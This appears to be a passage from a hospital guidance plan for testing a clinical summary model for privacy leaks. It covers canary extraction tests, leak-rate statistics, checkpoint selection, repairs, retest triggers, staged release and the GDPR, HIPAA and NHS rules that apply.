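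A hospital cannot test 333,000 summaries before release, because that is more than three years' output. It has to protect the most sensitive facts by design, for example by leaving letters that contain them out of the training data and preventing the search from opening other patients' charts. A single confirmed leak of such a fact blocks release, because it shows that the design has failed.

For relatives' information, the hospital tests 1,000 consultations instead of 333 so that a few failures don't decide the result. With three failures, the true rate could be as high as 0.86%, which is below the 1% limit. With four, it could be just over 1%, so four failures block release.

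A yearly limit on leaks can allow a high leak rate at a small site. A clinic that writes 5,000 summaries a year would need only about 830 clean ones to show that it has no more than 20 leaks a year, but that limit allows one leak in every 250 summaries. The plan therefore also caps leaks at 0.02% of summaries at every site.

For injection attacks, the number of ordinary summaries matters less. OWASP advises testers to assume that attackers know the attacks in the test, and to weigh how likely an attacker is to reach the input against how much harm would follow. It also warns against dismissing a serious outcome because it was rare in testing. For AI agents, which act through tools, OWASP asks for reports to give success rates instead of a single pass or fail. Under this plan, testers record the rate for every test, even when the decision is yes or no.

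### Choosing a checkpoint

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and later choose one to release. If they run the final privacy test on every checkpoint and report the best score, that score will probably make the checkpoint look more private than it is.

Suppose ten checkpoints would each leak 3% of secrets like those in the test. In a test with 100 canaries, any one checkpoint has about a 5% chance of leaking none. If the results were independent, there would be a 39% chance that at least one of the ten leaked none. Checkpoints from the same run are similar, so the real effect would be smaller, but the reported figure would still be biased.

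The developers may want to consider privacy when they choose a checkpoint, since an earlier one often memorises less. They can compare checkpoints on the development canaries and on summary quality for the 1,000 development patients. They then fix their choice and open the sealed canaries once. If the model fails, the hospital reports the failure and doesn't test another checkpoint on the same canaries.

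### What to do after a failure

The right repair depends on which test failed:

- **Only canaries with five copies leak.** The developers remove more duplicates, so that no detail appears more than twice, and retrain.
- **Canaries with one copy leak.** Removing duplicates won't help. The developers can train for fewer passes or use differential privacy, then check that the summaries are still accurate. They have to test with repeated sampling, because the earlier comparison of remedies gave different results under greedy decoding.
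- **Real details leak in response to appointment details.** The software can stop putting the patient's name, birth date and visit date in the prompt and add them to the finished summary itself. The hospital can also prevent users from typing their own prompts.
- **The search or a session leaks.** The hospital fixes the software and repeats the product tests. The model doesn't need retraining.

Restricting access protects patients' data from ordinary users, but the model still contains that data, and someone who steals its parameters can attack it without the product's controls. CNIL notes that limiting access can reduce the chance of identifying someone, but not necessarily to an insignificant level.

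A retrained model needs new canaries and the second group of 1,000 sealed patients, because the developers have already seen the results for the first group. The number of test rounds also needs a limit. If a faulty model has a 5% chance of passing by luck in each round and the repairs don't work, its chance of passing at least once in five rounds is 23%.

After two failed rounds, this hospital abandons fine-tuning. It can still build the product by giving the base model a few invented letters as examples in the prompt. The base model can't have memorised the hospital's letters in training, but the product still has to pass the search, session, injection and summary tests.

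### Changes that require a retest

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| New training letters, training settings or base model | All |
| A vendor's update to a model the hospital uses through an interface | All |
| New prompt, note template or output filter | Similar patients, injection, relatives, ordinary use |
| New records system, search index or access rules | Search, similar patients, injection |
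| New server or cache software | Sessions, similar patients |
| New department or type of user | Relatives and ordinary use, with that department's cases |
| A newly published attack | The extraction or injection test it affects |

A hospital can retest after a vendor's update only if it knows about the update. In their joint letter *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), NHS England and the UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, tell boards to secure contractual rights to audit the product and manage changes, including updates to the AI model.

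Under the last row of the table, a model can need a retest even when nothing at the hospital has changed. CNIL recommends regularly checking whether an earlier analysis still holds, because extraction methods improve.

### Staged release and monitoring

If the 5,000 summaries in the ordinary-use test contain no leaks, the true leak rate could still be 0.067%, or 67 leaks a year, which is above the hospital's limit of 20. A staged release can provide the remaining evidence while limiting the harm.

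In the first month, one department produces 2,000 summaries, and a second person checks each draft against its sources before it enters the record. Over the next three months, several departments produce another 10,000 with the same check, bringing the total checked to 17,000. If the checkers find no leaks in any of them, the upper limit on the leak rate falls to just under 0.02%, or 20 leaks a year. This limit holds only if the product hasn't changed, the checkers still catch 90% of leaks and few patients appear more than once.

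This rule will often stop a good product. If the true rate were only five leaks a year, the checkers would have a better than even chance of finding at least one in 17,000 summaries. A leak therefore pauses the release while the privacy officer traces the source, but it doesn't automatically end the project. If the only leak was of the less sensitive kind and has no cause that the hospital can fix, the plan extends the checks to about 26,000 summaries and allows no more leaks. The extension gives a product exactly at the limit about a 7% chance of passing, instead of 5%.

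The two stages last four months, the longest pilot allowed in NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, which covers tools that turn consultations into notes. The supplier must still follow the usual rules during a pilot. NHS England also tells hospitals to collect and analyse their own monitoring data, separately from the manufacturer's.

After full release, clinicians need a quick way to report a detail that may belong to someone else, so that they don't just delete it. The hospital can also keep clearly marked invented patients in the live records system. If a fact unique to one of them appears in a real patient's summary, the hospital knows that information has leaked.

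Investigating a report requires the original prompt and transcript, which the hospital may have deleted. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* allows hospitals to delete recordings and transcripts once a clinician has approved the summary, unless they need them to monitor safety and accuracy. This plan relies on that exception to keep them for 90 days, with access limited to investigators. Keeping them longer would let investigators trace more leaks, but a theft would expose more data.

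Someone also has to be able to switch the product off at any hour. In France, an organisation has 72 hours to notify CNIL of a data breach that is likely to put people at risk. CNIL can require the organisation to retrain or withdraw the model. However, an organisation that tested properly, kept good records and responded correctly may not be at fault if an unforeseeable new attack succeeds.

### What the rules require

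In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explains when a model counts as anonymous. The chance of getting personal data out of the model, by direct extraction or through queries, must be insignificant for every person in the training data, taking into account all means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. If the model isn't anonymous, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) continues to apply to it.

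The United States has no equivalent test for models. The existing HIPAA Security Rule requires reasonable and appropriate safeguards for electronic health information. It remains fully enforceable, according to *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* by the law firm Clark Hill. The government has moved its target for the final amendments from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), and that date could change again. Alston & Bird's *HHS Office for Civil Rights Delays Final HIPAA Security Rule Until 2027* (2026) also forecast changes to the separate Privacy Rule for August 2026, so a hospital should check the current text of both rules.

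In Britain, the MHRA decides which products count as medical devices. Its current position on scribes is in MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026).

| Source | What a hospital has to do | What is only recommended |
|---|---|---|
| EDPB and CNIL | Follow the GDPR unless the model is anonymous, and document the evidence for any claim that it is | Particular attacks to test, such as membership inference and reconstruction |
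| HIPAA | Protect electronic health information with reasonable and appropriate safeguards | No official extraction test or acceptable leak rate |
| NIST's taxonomy | Nothing | Common names for attacks and defences, useful as a checklist |
| OWASP | Nothing, unless a contract requires it | Testing the live configuration, reporting what went untested, and retesting after repairs |
| NHS England | Complete a clinical safety case, a hazard log and a data protection impact assessment, and have users approve every output | Checking performance for different accents and dialects |
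| MHRA | Follow medical device law if the product has a medical purpose | Designing risks out before relying on warnings |

The European test for anonymity is much harder to meet than this plan's release thresholds. If the extraction test finds nothing for the 500 randomly chosen patients, up to 0.6% of the 30,000 patients, or about 180 people, could still be exposed. The scan of all 50,000 letters makes that less likely, but the EDPB points out that passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attacks it included. The hospital should therefore treat its model as personal data even after a clean result. This applies even if the training letters meet HIPAA's Safe Harbor rule, because they could still be personal data in Europe.

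CNIL is working on a standard tool for these tests. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced the project, which includes France's cybersecurity agency. The *Appel à manifestation d'intérêt (AMI)* (2026) invited organisations to try the project's software library for extraction and re-identification tests. A shared tool would make results easier to compare, but a hospital would still have to decide what result is acceptable.

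British guidance has conflicted over whether a summary tool is a medical device. NHS England's guidance on adopting scribes describes AI summarisation as likely to qualify. On 29 July 2026 the MHRA decided that a product which only drafts discharge summaries for a clinician to review is not a device, and NHS England's letter of the same day adopts that position. The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that these tools also interpret and prioritise what people say. The hospital should follow the MHRA on device status, but the NHS safety requirements apply either way. If the product later starts suggesting diagnoses or ordering tests, it becomes a device.

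Even if the hospital follows the NHS guidance on scribes, it needs a separate legal basis for training on the 50,000 letters, and it has to establish one before planting the first canary. NHS England's information governance guidance allows implied consent as the basis for using a scribe to support a patient's own care, but this doesn't cover developing and training AI products, which have different requirements.
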